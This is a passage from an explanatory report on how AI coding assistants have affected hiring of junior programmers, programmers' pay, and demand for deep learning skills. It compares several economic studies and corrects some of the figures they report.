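Two checks address the possibility that reviews depress hiring for some other reason, such as annual budget cuts. In the first, Raymond and Dillon pretended that each review had happened a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale, and found no significant effect on hiring. This check is weak because they could follow hiring for only two quarters after the pretend reviews, and the real effect appeared mainly in the third and fourth. The second check is better because it uses accountants, whom nearly all the firms employ and whom a general hiring freeze would affect but a coding tool would not. Hiring of accountants didn't fall after the reviews.

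### Which jobs disappeared

The fall was mostly in junior jobs that consist largely of writing code. To identify these, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read people's written descriptions of their own jobs and estimate how much of each job was coding work that Copilot could help with. The share was 47 percent for software engineers, 36 percent for application developers, 33 percent for data engineers and 22 percent for engineers who test software. It was 19 percent for infrastructure engineers, who look after the servers and networks that software runs on, and 15 percent or less for cybersecurity, systems and design engineers.

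Hiring fell only for juniors in coding-heavy roles. Experienced people in those roles were about as likely to be hired as before, and so were juniors in other roles. Estimated junior hiring fell in all four coding-heavy roles and rose in all four of the others, but the separate estimates are too imprecise to show that any of the increases is real.

At the firms that the reviews induced to adopt Copilot, hiring of junior software engineers fell by an estimated 40 percent, with an interval from 72 percent fewer hires to 1 percent more. Hiring of experienced software engineers fell by an estimated 15 percent, but the interval runs from 56 percent fewer hires to 64 percent more, so Copilot could have cut their hiring a good deal or raised it. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for either estimate. The gap between junior and senior hiring widened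 significantly more in coding-heavy roles than in other technical roles. Because the comparison is within firms, a freeze that hit all technical hiring equally couldn't have caused this.

Of the three channels, a change in demand can't explain why juniors and seniors diverged, because a firm that decides to make more software needs more of both. Either AI saved more labor on the juniors' tasks or the tasks moved to seniors, and the data can't distinguish between these. Raymond and Dillon suggest that a junior's coding is easier to separate from the rest of the job. A senior colleague can describe a small feature, give it to a junior or an AI tool, and check the result. The senior's own coding is tied to decisions about how the system should work and responsibility for what happens when it fails.

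"Junior" here covers the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority levels, and the junior software engineers had finished their bachelor's degrees 4.8 years earlier on average. Many were therefore in a second or third job, so the effect on new graduates could be larger or smaller than 40 percent.

Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into the four coding-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cuts this share to 52 percent. For a teenager who likes computers, infrastructure and security jobs may be a better way into the field than before, but they were always the smaller part of the market, and agents can now do much of that work too.

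Firms didn't become visibly pickier about the juniors they still hired. The share with graduate degrees and the average time since their bachelor's degree didn't clearly change. But online profiles don't show how well someone programs, so firms may have raised their standards in ways the data don't capture.

Experienced software engineers hired after a review were 4.7 percentage points more likely than previous hires to have a graduate degree, and had 1.28 more years since their bachelor's degree. Hiring from outside the firm fell by about 13 percent, while moves within it held up. The higher qualifications fit the idea that AI raises the value of experience, but the increase in years looks too large. It is an average over all reviewed firms, and the reviews changed adoption at only about a fifth of them. If Copilot caused the whole increase, experienced hires at that fifth would need roughly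 six extra years since their degree, on top of an average of 8.7. That is hard to believe, so part of the increase probably comes from chance or from gaps in the profile data, since roughly half the profiles don't give the year of the degree.

More than half the firms in the study already employed technical workers in India, and an AI tool might make it easier to move work there. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that Copilot shifted hiring to India, and the estimated fall in hiring was slightly larger there than at home. But these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate shift in either direction.

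### How much of the slump Copilot explains

Average technical hiring in the sample fell 29 percent, from 55.3 people per firm per quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. The estimated effect of Copilot is also 29 percent, but the match is a coincidence, because the drop in average hiring reflects all causes at all firms, while the estimate covers only Copilot's effect at the firms that adopted it.

Copilot's share of the 16.1 lost hires depends on which firms it affected and how strongly. Raymond and Dillon calculated that share in three ways.

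| Assumption | Lost hires per firm per quarter due to Copilot | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm reacted to a review as the average firm did | 1.7 | 10 percent |
| Only firms that the reviews induced to buy Copilot cut hiring | 3 | 19 percent |
| Every firm with Copilot cut hiring as much as those did | 8.1 | 51 percent |

Even under the last assumption, Raymond and Dillon conclude that a general contraction in technical occupations explains at least half of the fall. That contraction also hit firms that never bought Copilot, which supports the view that interest rates, over-hiring or the tax rule caused much of the early decline.

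The "at least half" figure is uncertain because the calculation uses the central estimates and ignores their wide intervals. Raymond and Dillon also point out that 51 percent isn't a true upper limit. Firms that bought Copilot without needing a review may have cut hiring by more or less than the others. The half that Copilot doesn't explain could still include other effects of AI, such as programmers using ChatGPT on their own or managers hiring less because they expected better tools.

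The calculation covers all technical hiring. Junior software engineers were hit harder than the average technical worker, so Copilot may explain more of the fall in their hiring, but the study doesn't estimate that share.

### A larger sample of American firms

Hosseini and Lichtinger studied 281,111 American firms in all industries up to March 2025. They had no purchase records, so they counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one job advertisement seeking someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. This gave them 10,433 adopters, which made up less than 4 percent of the firms but had 16 percent of the jobs.

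From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed nearly the same path at adopters and other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing faster than elsewhere, as it had for years. The fall in junior jobs was largest in the occupations most exposed to AI. Juniors became less likely to leave, so the fall came from slower hiring.

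Hosseini and Lichtinger's figure of a roughly 80 percent fall in junior hiring at adopting firms needs correcting. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter, which they divide by an average of 5.06 junior hires. That appears to be the average for all firms, most of them small. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so four fewer is a fall of about 25 percent. The smaller figure also fits the rest of their results. An adopter had something like 226 junior employees, so four fewer hires and one fewer departure per quarter would shrink that group by about 18 people in six quarters, or 8 percent, close to the 9 percent they found.

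They also tested their explanation for why juniors lose out, using an AI model to list the tasks mentioned in job advertisements. Tasks AI can do well became rarer in adopters' advertisements for juniors, relative to other firms', but not in those for seniors. This result is only borderline significant. They found no sign that juniors were taking over tasks seniors used to do, the only effect in their theoretical model that would have helped juniors.

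Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, examined 9.4 million job advertisements from across the American economy, dated January 2021 to June 2025. They found that the advertised work became less exposed to AI from late 2023. About half of this change came from employers advertising different kinds of job, and about 40 percent from employers changing the tasks within the same kind of job. Senior positions changed mostly because employers advertised different kinds of job, while junior positions changed in both ways. So a beginner may find fewer openings, and a job with the same title may involve different tasks.

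Hosseini and Lichtinger's results by university are more directly useful to a teenager. Junior employment fell most among graduates of mid-ranked universities, and less among graduates of the most and least prestigious ones. The results don't show why. Top employers may still compete for graduates of famous universities, and graduates of the least selective ones may do work that AI affects less.

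The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment at the adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when few of them had posted their first AI advertisement. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT led managers to stop hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, since hiring fewer people now is easier than dismissing them later. If managers expected too much too soon, some of the lost jobs could come back.

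Another possibility is that the adopters were the kind of firm that was about to cut junior jobs anyway. Half of them are in information or professional services, which had a difficult 2023. The researchers got similar results when they compared firms within the same broad industry, and they found that adopters hadn't been more sensitive than other firms to earlier interest-rate surprises. These checks help, but a broad industry category such as "information" includes both software companies and film studios. Raymond and Dillon's review dates deal with this problem better, because a firm's review date doesn't depend on what kind of firm it is, apart from its size.

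### Firms that hired more beginners

Matthew Baird and three colleagues at LinkedIn and GitHub found the opposite in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, published in 2026 in *Contemporary Economic Policy*. Firms with Copilot were about 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, and entry-level hires accounted for the increase. The new hires listed about 5 percent more non-programming skills and no fewer programming skills. The researchers followed tens of thousands of firms over six years, according to Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, an interview with one of them.

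The three studies measured different things.

| Study | What counts as adopting | What happened to juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Buying Copilot because of a scheduled review | About 40 percent fewer junior software engineers hired per quarter |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising for someone to build AI into the firm's work | About 9 percent fewer junior employees after six quarters |
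| Baird and colleagues | Buying Copilot | A higher monthly chance of hiring a software engineer, mainly at entry level |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from which firms choose to buy Copilot. Growing firms hire more people and buy more software, so firms with Copilot would hire more often even if it had no effect. The adopters in Raymond and Dillon's study were already growing about twice as fast as other firms before Copilot went on sale. Baird and colleagues report an association, which is compatible with this explanation.

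The choice of measure could account for some of the rest. A firm's chance of hiring anyone in a given month can rise while the number of people it hires falls. If a firm goes from hiring six engineers in each of nine months of the year to hiring four in each of ten, its monthly chance of hiring rises, but its yearly hires fall from 54 to 40. A large firm already hires someone nearly every month, so its chance can hardly rise, and the measure mostly reflects changes at smaller firms.

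Smaller firms might also react differently. They are more likely to have projects they couldn't previously afford, so cheaper software could lead them to expand, as in the last row of the numerical example. Both results could then be right, with large firms hiring fewer beginners while smaller ones hire more. Nobody has yet tested this with purchase dates as good as Raymond and Dillon's.

Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, so its employees worked on both the study that found fewer junior hires and the one that found more. The researchers' employers therefore don't explain why the studies disagree.

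In Denmark, young workers did no worse at firms that adopted AI than at others, which supports neither side. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also cites research in which jobs were hurt less when AI's abilities were concentrated in a few of their tasks, probably because people could spend the saved time on the rest of their work. The paper concludes that the firm-level studies rule out AI replacing workers everywhere.

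For large employers, Raymond and Dillon's result deserves the most weight because theirs is the only one of these studies in which the firm's own plans did not determine when it adopted a coding assistant. Their result suggests that junior coding jobs at these firms probably fall, but it doesn't show very precisely by how much. For small firms, the evidence is too limited to say whether junior hiring rises or falls.

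Even an accurate figure for the firms studied wouldn't give the effect on the whole economy. Graduates turned down by large firms may find jobs at smaller ones, so total junior employment could fall by less than 40 percent. Or firms with Copilot could take customers from rivals without it, and the rivals would then cut jobs that this kind of comparison doesn't count as an effect of AI.

### The same study with agents

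Raymond and Dillon studied a tool that completed code and answered questions. GitHub's autonomous agent appeared about six weeks before their data end, and the business versions of Claude Code and Cursor came out later in 2025. Their estimates therefore provide almost no direct evidence about tools that can take over a whole task from a junior developer.

The same method would work for agents, since AI companies also sell new products through existing contracts with scheduled reviews. A researcher would need a vendor's sales records, the review dates it had set before it began selling an agent, and the same kind of hiring data. Firms with early reviews would again be the test group, and firms still waiting for their reviews would be the comparison group.

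The results would help distinguish between several possibilities. If agents replace junior labor more completely than autocomplete did, junior hiring should fall by more than 40 percent, and experienced engineers and infrastructure roles should start to show losses too. If cheaper software is leading firms to build much more of it, hiring at adopters should recover, probably first among seniors, who are needed to review the agents' work. If managers cut junior hiring in 2023 because they overestimated AI, early adopters should be hiring juniors again by now. But they might also be doing so because a firm that stops training juniors eventually runs short of seniors.

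A repeat of the study would be harder to interpret. By late 2025 most large firms already had some AI coding tool, so it would measure the effect of moving from autocomplete to agents rather than the effect of AI as a whole. Firms may also be too eager to wait for a review. Reviews might then change adoption at one firm in twenty instead of one in five, and the researchers would have to multiply the difference in hiring, and its error, by 20 instead of 5. And since firms often pay for agents according to use, how much a firm spends on them matters more than whether it has bought one.

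Firms whose reviews fell in late 2025 have now had about a year with agents. Raymond and Dillon found that the effect on hiring took three to four quarters to appear, so a first comparison could be possible in 2027. That is about two years before someone who is fifteen today would look for work straight from school.

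## What has happened to programmers' pay

Employed programmers still earn good money, and advertised pay for the most experienced has risen faster than prices. But researchers have found almost no evidence that people earn more because they use AI. New computing graduates can expect to earn less than earlier classes did, partly because fewer of them get programming jobs.

### Why higher output need not raise pay

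Pass-through is economists' term for the share of a productivity gain that goes to wages. Suppose a programmer builds 10 features a year, which the firm sells for $20,000 each. With an AI tool, the programmer builds 12, and the two extra features are worth $40,000 at the old price. The firm might keep that money as profit. If its rivals have the same tool, competition may push the price down to about $16,700, which would give customers the whole gain. The programmer gets a raise only if another employer would pay more to hire them. A tool that speeds up every programmer doesn't make any one of them scarcer, so whether employers would pay more depends on how much more software people want to buy.

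Pay is also slow to fall. Employers seldom cut the salaries of current employees, and it is awkward to pay a new hire far less than a colleague in a similar job. A firm that needs less junior work therefore tends to hire fewer juniors at roughly the old salary. Real pay can still fall if raises don't keep up with inflation. If prices rise 3 percent a year, a three-year salary freeze cuts real pay by about 8 percent.

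### Base pay in the payroll records

The ADP records that show a 19 percent employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI also contain base salaries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted the salaries for inflation and found little difference in pay trends by age or exposure.

If a firm stops hiring beginners, the average pay of its young staff rises even if nobody gets a raise, because those who remain have been there longer and earn more. The researchers therefore also looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages and the difference was small next to the employment gap. Starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship with exposure, while older new hires did slightly better in exposed jobs than elsewhere.

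Software developers were a partial exception. After ChatGPT came out, base pay for those aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers, though the difference had shrunk by mid-2026. The faster growth isn't necessarily good news for beginners, because firms may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid ones.

The biggest weakness of the pay data is that they cover only base salary. They leave out bonuses and company stock, which are largest in well-paid jobs that are highly exposed to AI. If AI has made senior engineers richer through stock, these records would not show it.

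Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat pay. AI may be taking over both simple and expert tasks, with opposite effects on wages that roughly cancel out. Or wages may be slow to adjust, in which case today's steady starting salaries are weak evidence of what they will be in 2030.

### The Danish test

The most direct test of whether AI users earn more is a Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). It surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, in late 2023 and late 2024. Each survey went to 115,000 people and got about 25,000 usable replies. The study linked these replies to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, then compared chatbot users with non-users of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release.

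Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users without such encouragement, and other users earned about 4 percent more, but both groups had earned that much more before chatbots existed. After subtracting this earlier difference, the researchers found that using AI had close to zero effect on earnings. Their confidence interval excludes an average gain or loss of more than 2 percent in either earnings or hours. In the survey, 97.7 percent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

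A limit of 2 percent sounds strict, but early AI use didn't save much time. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement*, cite surveys in which American workers reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours with generative AI. If all of that had turned into pay, the raise would have been about 2 percent, which the Danish study could easily have missed. (The American figure includes people who don't use AI, so Danish users probably saved more.)

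The heavy users are better evidence. Someone who saves an hour of an eight-hour day can do about 14 percent more work in the same time. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in earnings even among people who reported saving more than an hour a day, and they would probably have detected a 7 percent raise. Some of these people may have overestimated the time they saved, as METR's developers did. Others may not have used it for anything an employer would pay for. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

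Danish developers negotiate their pay individually, while unions negotiate for teachers, so developers' pay could have responded more than most. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect for developers either, although the estimate for a single occupation is much less precise than the average across occupations.

For a teenager, the study has three larger gaps. It sampled people who held a job in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so the earnings comparison leaves out anyone who tried and failed to get one. It also compares users with non-users, so it would miss a fall in pay that affected all developers equally. The researchers argue from a model of the labor market that any such fall must have been small. Finally, the records end before coding agents came into wide use, even though the paper was updated in March 2026.

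AI users who moved to a different occupation did see their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. They were too few to affect the average, though, and people who change jobs often get a raise anyway. AI use was associated especially with moves into IT support and office work, where newcomers need no formal credentials. A chatbot may help outsiders get into such jobs, which would mean more competition for someone who spent their teens learning to fix computers.

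### How average pay can hide a fall

Suppose that 80 of every 100 computing graduates used to get programming jobs at $90,000, and the other 20 took other work at $45,000. The average graduate earned $81,000. Now suppose that only 65 get programming jobs, at $92,000, and the other 35 still earn $45,000. Programmers' pay has risen by 2 percent, but the average graduate earns about $75,600, or 7 percent less. A fifteen-year-old doesn't yet know which group they will be in, so the average for all graduates is the relevant figure for them.

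Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, rated college majors by how exposed to AI their recent graduates' usual jobs are. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, describes their results from administrative records. In the most exposed tenth of majors, which includes computer science, accounting and journalism, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by five percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Initial earnings fell by 13 percent, about as much as in a large recession.

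If the 13 percent loss covers only graduates who had a job, the average loss across all graduates is larger. For example, if 80 in 100 used to have a job and 75 do now, the whole group's earnings would be about 18 percent lower.

About half of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail, and the other half from lower earnings within the industries that normally hire them. Earnings within those industries can fall even while base pay stays steady, as it did at ADP's clients, because a graduate who hoped to write software may take a lower-paid technical support job in the same industry. The earnings records may also include bonuses, which base pay leaves out.

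This research doesn't show that AI caused the whole loss. Interest rates and over-hiring also affected computing graduates in those years, and there were far more graduates than before. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) attributes part of the field's high unemployment to the huge numbers who enrolled during the boom.

Studies of whole occupations disagree about whether AI raises or lowers pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to language models. A newer paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), found that wage growth since 2022 slowed more in exposed occupations. By 2026, wages in a fully exposed occupation were about 8 percent lower than they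 would have been with no exposure, although the researchers don't claim that AI caused this.

The later date may explain part of the difference, and so may the mix of workers. Suppose a firm has 30 juniors earning $90,000 and 70 seniors earning $150,000, for an average salary of $132,000. If the number of juniors falls to 20, the average rises to nearly $137,000, although nobody has had a raise. In a study that doesn't adjust for experience, this would look like AI raising pay.

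### What graduates and senior developers earn

The newest detailed figures on unemployment and pay for computing graduates come from 2024 survey data, which the New York Fed (2026) published by college major in February. It defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, and counts them as underemployed if their job typically doesn't require one. Techstrong.it reproduces the main figures.

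| Major | Unemployed | Underemployed | Median early-career pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer engineering | 7.8 percent | 15.8 percent | $90,000 |
| Computer science | 7.0 percent | 19.1 percent | $87,000 |
| Philosophy | 5.1 percent | 47.1 percent | $52,000 |
| All majors | 4.2 percent | 39.4 percent | $58,000 |

Philosophy graduates were less likely to be unemployed than computer science graduates, as newspapers have often reported, but nearly half of the philosophers were in jobs that don't need a degree. About three in four computer science graduates had a job that does, compared with fewer than three in five graduates overall. Computer science graduates who worked full-time also earned $29,000 more than the typical graduate. That figure leaves out people without a full-time job, so it can stay high while a typical graduate's prospects get worse.

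The unemployment rates for single majors are unreliable because they rest on small samples, as EIG's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* points out. The rise in the computer science rate from 6.1 percent in an earlier edition to 7.0 percent could be mostly chance. Hollingsworth and Forster of the Associated Press report a newer figure of about 7.1 percent for computer science and computer engineering graduates together, which suggests that little had changed by September 2026.

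According to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), 5.2 percent of graduates across all majors were unemployed in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest rate in more than a year, but underemployment rose slightly to 42.5 percent. Some graduates may have stopped looking for the job they wanted and taken another.

Lichtenberg reports more recent figures from the Burning Glass Institute, which cover advertised pay from early 2022 to early 2026 and separate beginners from experienced developers. The median for senior software developers rose from $137,000 to $173,000, or 26 percent. For entry-level jobs it rose from about $95,000 to $114,000, or 20 percent, though it had reached around $118,000 in late 2025. Consumer prices rose by roughly 15 percent over those four years, so real advertised pay grew by about 10 percent for seniors and 4 percent for beginners.

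These figures are evidence against a collapse in beginners' pay, which remains far above the cost of an AI subscription. The gap between senior and beginner pay has widened, as one would expect if the payoff has moved to experienced people. But the figures measure advertised pay, which can differ from what people receive. Several states, including California, began requiring employers to publish salary ranges during this period, which probably added many high-paying jobs to the data. Employers also raised the requirements for the remaining entry-level jobs, so a beginner offered $114,000 in 2026 may be better prepared than one offered $95,000 in 2022.

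### Whether a bad start does lasting damage

Most of what economists know about starting a career in a weak job market comes from studies of recessions. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz studied Canadian graduates and found in 2012 that a typical recession cut initial earnings by about 9 percent. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. In 2010, Lisa Kahn found longer-lasting losses among white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. Each extra percentage point of national unemployment cut their starting wages by 6 to 7 percent, and the loss was still about 2.5 percent fifteen years later.

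If the 13 percent pay loss for graduates in AI-exposed majors faded as it did in Canada, it would total about 70 percent of one year's pay over ten years. On a salary of $87,000, that is about $62,000, ignoring raises. The loss is serious, but it equals only about two years of the $29,000 annual pay gap between computer science and the typical major.

Whether it will fade that way depends on the cause. The Canadian graduates recovered largely by moving to better employers once hiring picked up. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that the cause of graduates' troubles is a low hiring rate in all industries, not AI. If so, the recession research applies fairly directly, and most of the damage should fade.

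If AI is the main cause, the jobs these graduates would have moved up into may not come back. Someone who spends three years working in a shop also misses the practice needed to become a senior programmer. On the other hand, the rest of the economy is healthier than in a recession, so computing graduates have better alternatives. Orr and colleagues' results so far suggest some recovery, since the losses shrink over time after graduation, though they remain substantial.

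Graduates can stay in low-level jobs for years. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) cites an analysis by the Strada Institute and Burning Glass in which 52 percent of graduates were in jobs that don't require a degree within a year of leaving college, and 45 percent were a decade later. This doesn't show that a bad first job caused the later ones, because people with weaker skills or less marketable degrees are more likely to have both.

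### How to tell whether the gains reach pay

The Danish study would be much more informative with records through 2026, because agents save far more time than the chatbots of 2024 did. A raise too small to detect then might be visible now. The study would also need to count bonuses and stock, and to follow everyone who trained as a programmer, including those who now work in shops.

New hires' pay should respond first, since a firm can change an offer more easily than an existing salary. Raymond and Dillon's contract reviews could help test whether programmers are getting the gains from agents. If they are, firms whose reviews led them to buy agents early should soon offer more for the same experience than firms still waiting. If revenue per programmer rises at the early firms but their offers don't, the owners are keeping the gain. Falling software prices would mean customers are getting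 it.

If pay has merely been slow to fall, starting salaries for juniors should also lag behind inflation for several years, even at firms that have resumed hiring. Advertised entry-level pay has slipped since late 2025, which could be the start of this lag or an ordinary fluctuation.

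## Jobs and pay for people with deep learning skills

Job advertisements suggest that deep learning skills mostly didn't protect beginners when firms cut junior hiring after 2022. Westby and colleagues, whose vacancy study found junior software jobs disappearing faster than senior ones, also counted the software vacancies that asked for at least one AI or machine learning skill, such as PyTorch, a popular tool for building neural networks. Between October 2022 and October 2024, these vacancies fell from 1,915 to 1,029 for junior jobs and from 4,338 to 3,934 for senior jobs.

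These counts fell by about 46 and 9 percent. The paper reports 86.1 and 10.3 percent because it divides each drop by the later count instead of the earlier one. Juniors' share of the vacancies asking for AI skills still fell from 31 to 21 percent.

The 46 percent fall in junior vacancies asking for AI skills needs to be compared with the fall in software vacancies generally. The share of software vacancies that asked for an AI skill rose from 10.5 to 13.1 percent, which implies that the total number of software vacancies fell by roughly 36 percent. If junior vacancies had by then fallen about 15 percent further than senior ones, as they had in the first year after ChatGPT, junior vacancies as a whole were down a little over 40 percent and senior ones about a third. Senior vacancies that asked for AI skills fell only 9 percent, while junior ones did no better than other junior vacancies. The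 calculation is rough because it rests on two single months and combines figures that may not cover exactly the same advertisements.

Westby and colleagues also projected each skill's trend forward from the year before ChatGPT. In November 2023, juniors made up 16.8 percent of the vacancies asking for machine learning, compared with the 33.5 percent projected. This is weaker evidence than the counts, because a straight line through one year of data can be far off. For example, the same method predicted a junior share of zero for communication skills.

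The study covers only jobs the government classifies as software development, which leaves out data scientists and research scientists. Demand for specialists was rising at the time. According to Bloomberry's *The job market for software engineers in 2024*, openings rose 70 percent for machine learning engineers and 80 percent for AI scientists between the winter of 2022–23 and the next. So employers wanted more deep learning skills while advertising fewer junior software jobs that called for them. Both can happen if employers want people who have already done the work elsewhere.

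### The rebound in 2025 and 2026

Demand has since grown much faster. PwC found that advertisements worldwide for what it calls AI specialist jobs rose by 68.9 percent from 2024 to 2025, while all job advertisements rose by 8.6 percent. In a random sample of ten million American advertisements, *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025, updated October 2026) found AI skills in 1 to 1.5 percent before late 2022 and in nearly 3.5 percent by the end of 2025.

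Many of the jobs counted as AI jobs are not very specialized. The counts use a list of skills kept by Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements, and an advertisement needs only one skill from the list to count as an AI job, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*. Lightcast updates the list every year, so some of the growth may come from new names for skills employers already wanted. PwC gives prompt engineering, or writing good instructions for a language model, as an example of an advanced AI skill.

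Far fewer employers ask for deep learning than for AI skills in general. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found AI skills in 2.6 percent of American job advertisements in 2025. Machine learning appeared in 0.99 percent and neural networks in 0.20 percent, so about one AI advertisement in thirteen mentioned neural networks. The neural networks figure somewhat understates demand for deep learning, because an employer who wants it may write only "machine learning" or name a tool.

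CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* reports that "AI engineer" was the fastest-growing job title for young workers for the second year in a row. The title hardly existed in 2022, so it can grow very fast and still employ few people. LinkedIn added 639,000 AI-related job postings in the US between 2023 and 2025, of which 75,000 were for AI engineers. That is about 25,000 a year, apparently for people at every level of experience, in a country with 1.7 million software developers.

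Most of the growth in American software vacancies in the year to May 2026 was in senior jobs. Postings for forward-deployed engineers, who build AI into a customer's daily work, rose more than fifteenfold in a year, according to *Inside the AI Revolution* by LinkUp, which collects job advertisements. LinkUp warns that these jobs need senior skills and are "not a landing spot for entry-level workers".

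LinkUp also says that entry-level postings in general are down 70 percent, but LinkedIn says in the World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) that the share of entry-level roles has largely returned to its historical norm. These claims are hard to reconcile, probably because the two companies define "entry-level" differently, so the 70 percent figure is a poor basis for any estimate.

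### Experience and degree requirements

Machine learning engineer is the best-known job for people who train neural networks, and few of these jobs are open to beginners. 365 Data Science's *Machine Learning Engineer Job Outlook 2026* analyzed 1,157 American listings from the job site Glassdoor. Of these, 36.2 percent required a doctorate and 23.9 percent mentioned no degree, which leaves about 40 percent that asked for a bachelor's or master's. Most employers wanted two to six years of experience. Dataquest reports that 3 percent of a sample of the same size, or about 35 listings, were entry-level. It also cites an analysis of 13,776 postings in which the median requirement was about five years of experience.

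Both companies sell data science courses. They have a commercial reason to make the field look open to newcomers, so their low figures for entry-level jobs are fairly believable. The doctorate figure is less reliable, because such a count can easily mix up employers who require a doctorate with those who only prefer one. Job advertisements also miss some entry-level jobs, since a firm may hire an intern permanently without advertising the post.

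The 3 percent is far below the 21 percent junior share in Westby and colleagues' October 2024 figures. Part of the gap exists because they count anyone with up to three years' experience as junior. The rest is probably because they counted ordinary software jobs that mention an AI skill, which are easier for a beginner to get than jobs with "machine learning" in the title.

The three layers of skill therefore lead to different jobs with different barriers.

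| Kind of job | What the person does | Main barrier for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Applying models, such as AI engineer | Connects existing models to a firm's data and software and checks the results | Competition from many other people who can do it, and a preference for experience in some of the fastest-growing posts |
| Training and running models, such as machine learning engineer | Trains or adapts models, puts them into service and keeps them accurate | Around five years' experience, often with a master's degree or doctorate |
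| Research | Designs new methods and tests them in experiments | Usually a master's degree or doctorate |

Teenagers are most likely to misjudge the middle row. A school project usually ends when the network has learned to sort its pictures. Dataquest stresses that a machine learning engineer's project isn't finished until the model runs and stays accurate without its maker, and 38.5 percent of the postings it discusses ask for experience in monitoring models. For example, a model that predicts a shop's sales gets worse as customers' habits change, and somebody has to notice and retrain it. Doing that requires a live system with real users, which few people have before their first job.

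A doctorate opens more of these jobs but delays the payoff. Someone who is fifteen in 2026 and takes a four-year degree followed by a five-year doctorate would start work in about 2038. Which skills employers will pay for by then depends heavily on how much of this work AI does.

### What the 62 percent pay premium measures

PwC reports that jobs asking for AI skills pay 62 percent more on average, up from 57 percent a year earlier. Within each of 16 sectors, it compares the average advertised salary of jobs that list an AI skill with the average for all other jobs, then averages the results across sectors. PwC describes the result as the difference between similar workers, such as two lawyers of whom only one has AI skills, but the calculation doesn't control for occupation. It also doesn't control for education, experience or location, as PwC acknowledges.

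Suppose a supermarket chain advertises 90 jobs in its shops at $35,000, eight ordinary software jobs at $120,000 and two software jobs that require AI skills at $126,000. The AI skills add 5 percent to a programmer's pay. PwC's method would give a premium of 200 percent, because it compares the AI jobs with all the other jobs, which pay about $42,000 on average. This probably explains why PwC's premium is highest, at 118 percent, in consumer markets, where many of the other jobs are in shops.

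The wage premium for AI skills can also jump from year to year. Employment Hero's *AI Skills Now Pay 34% More in the UK* reports PwC's finding that the UK premium rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 34.2 percent in 2025. The mix of jobs that list these skills probably changed, since the skills themselves are unlikely to have tripled in value in a year.

Academic researchers get lower figures by comparing job advertisements that are alike in other ways. *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages* (World Economic Forum, 2026) draws on more than 10 million British job postings and reports a 23 percent premium, compared with 13 percent for a master's degree and 8 percent for a bachelor's. Castaneda and colleagues estimate that the American premium reached almost 30 percent by the end of 2025. They compare jobs in the same industry and state that require similar education and experience, but not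 necessarily in the same occupation, so their estimate still includes part of the pay gap between, say, engineers and recruiters at similar companies.

The most careful comparison is *New Skills, Higher Pay?* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026), which used more than 53 million American job advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The economists looked at skills that hardly appeared in advertisements in 2010 and 2011, and had ChatGPT sort the AI-related ones into skills for building AI tools and skills for using them. They then compared jobs advertised by the same firm in the same year, adjusting for pay differences between occupations and between counties. Jobs that asked for skills for building AI tools offered about 9 percent more pay, and jobs that asked for skills for using them offered about 4 percent more. When they compared only jobs in the same combination of occupation, industry and county, the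 premiums fell to about 6 and 1 percent.

| Estimate | Jobs compared | Advertised pay premium |
|---|---|---|
| PwC, worldwide, 2025 | All jobs in the same sector | 62 percent |
| Castaneda and colleagues, US, end of 2025 | Same industry and state, similar education and experience | Almost 30 percent |
| World Economic Forum, UK | Otherwise comparable candidates | 23 percent |
| Koll and colleagues, US, 2020–24, building AI | Same firm, allowing for occupation and county | 9 percent, or 6 in the strictest comparison |
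| Koll and colleagues, US, 2020–24, using AI | Same firm, allowing for occupation and county | 4 percent, or 1 in the strictest comparison |

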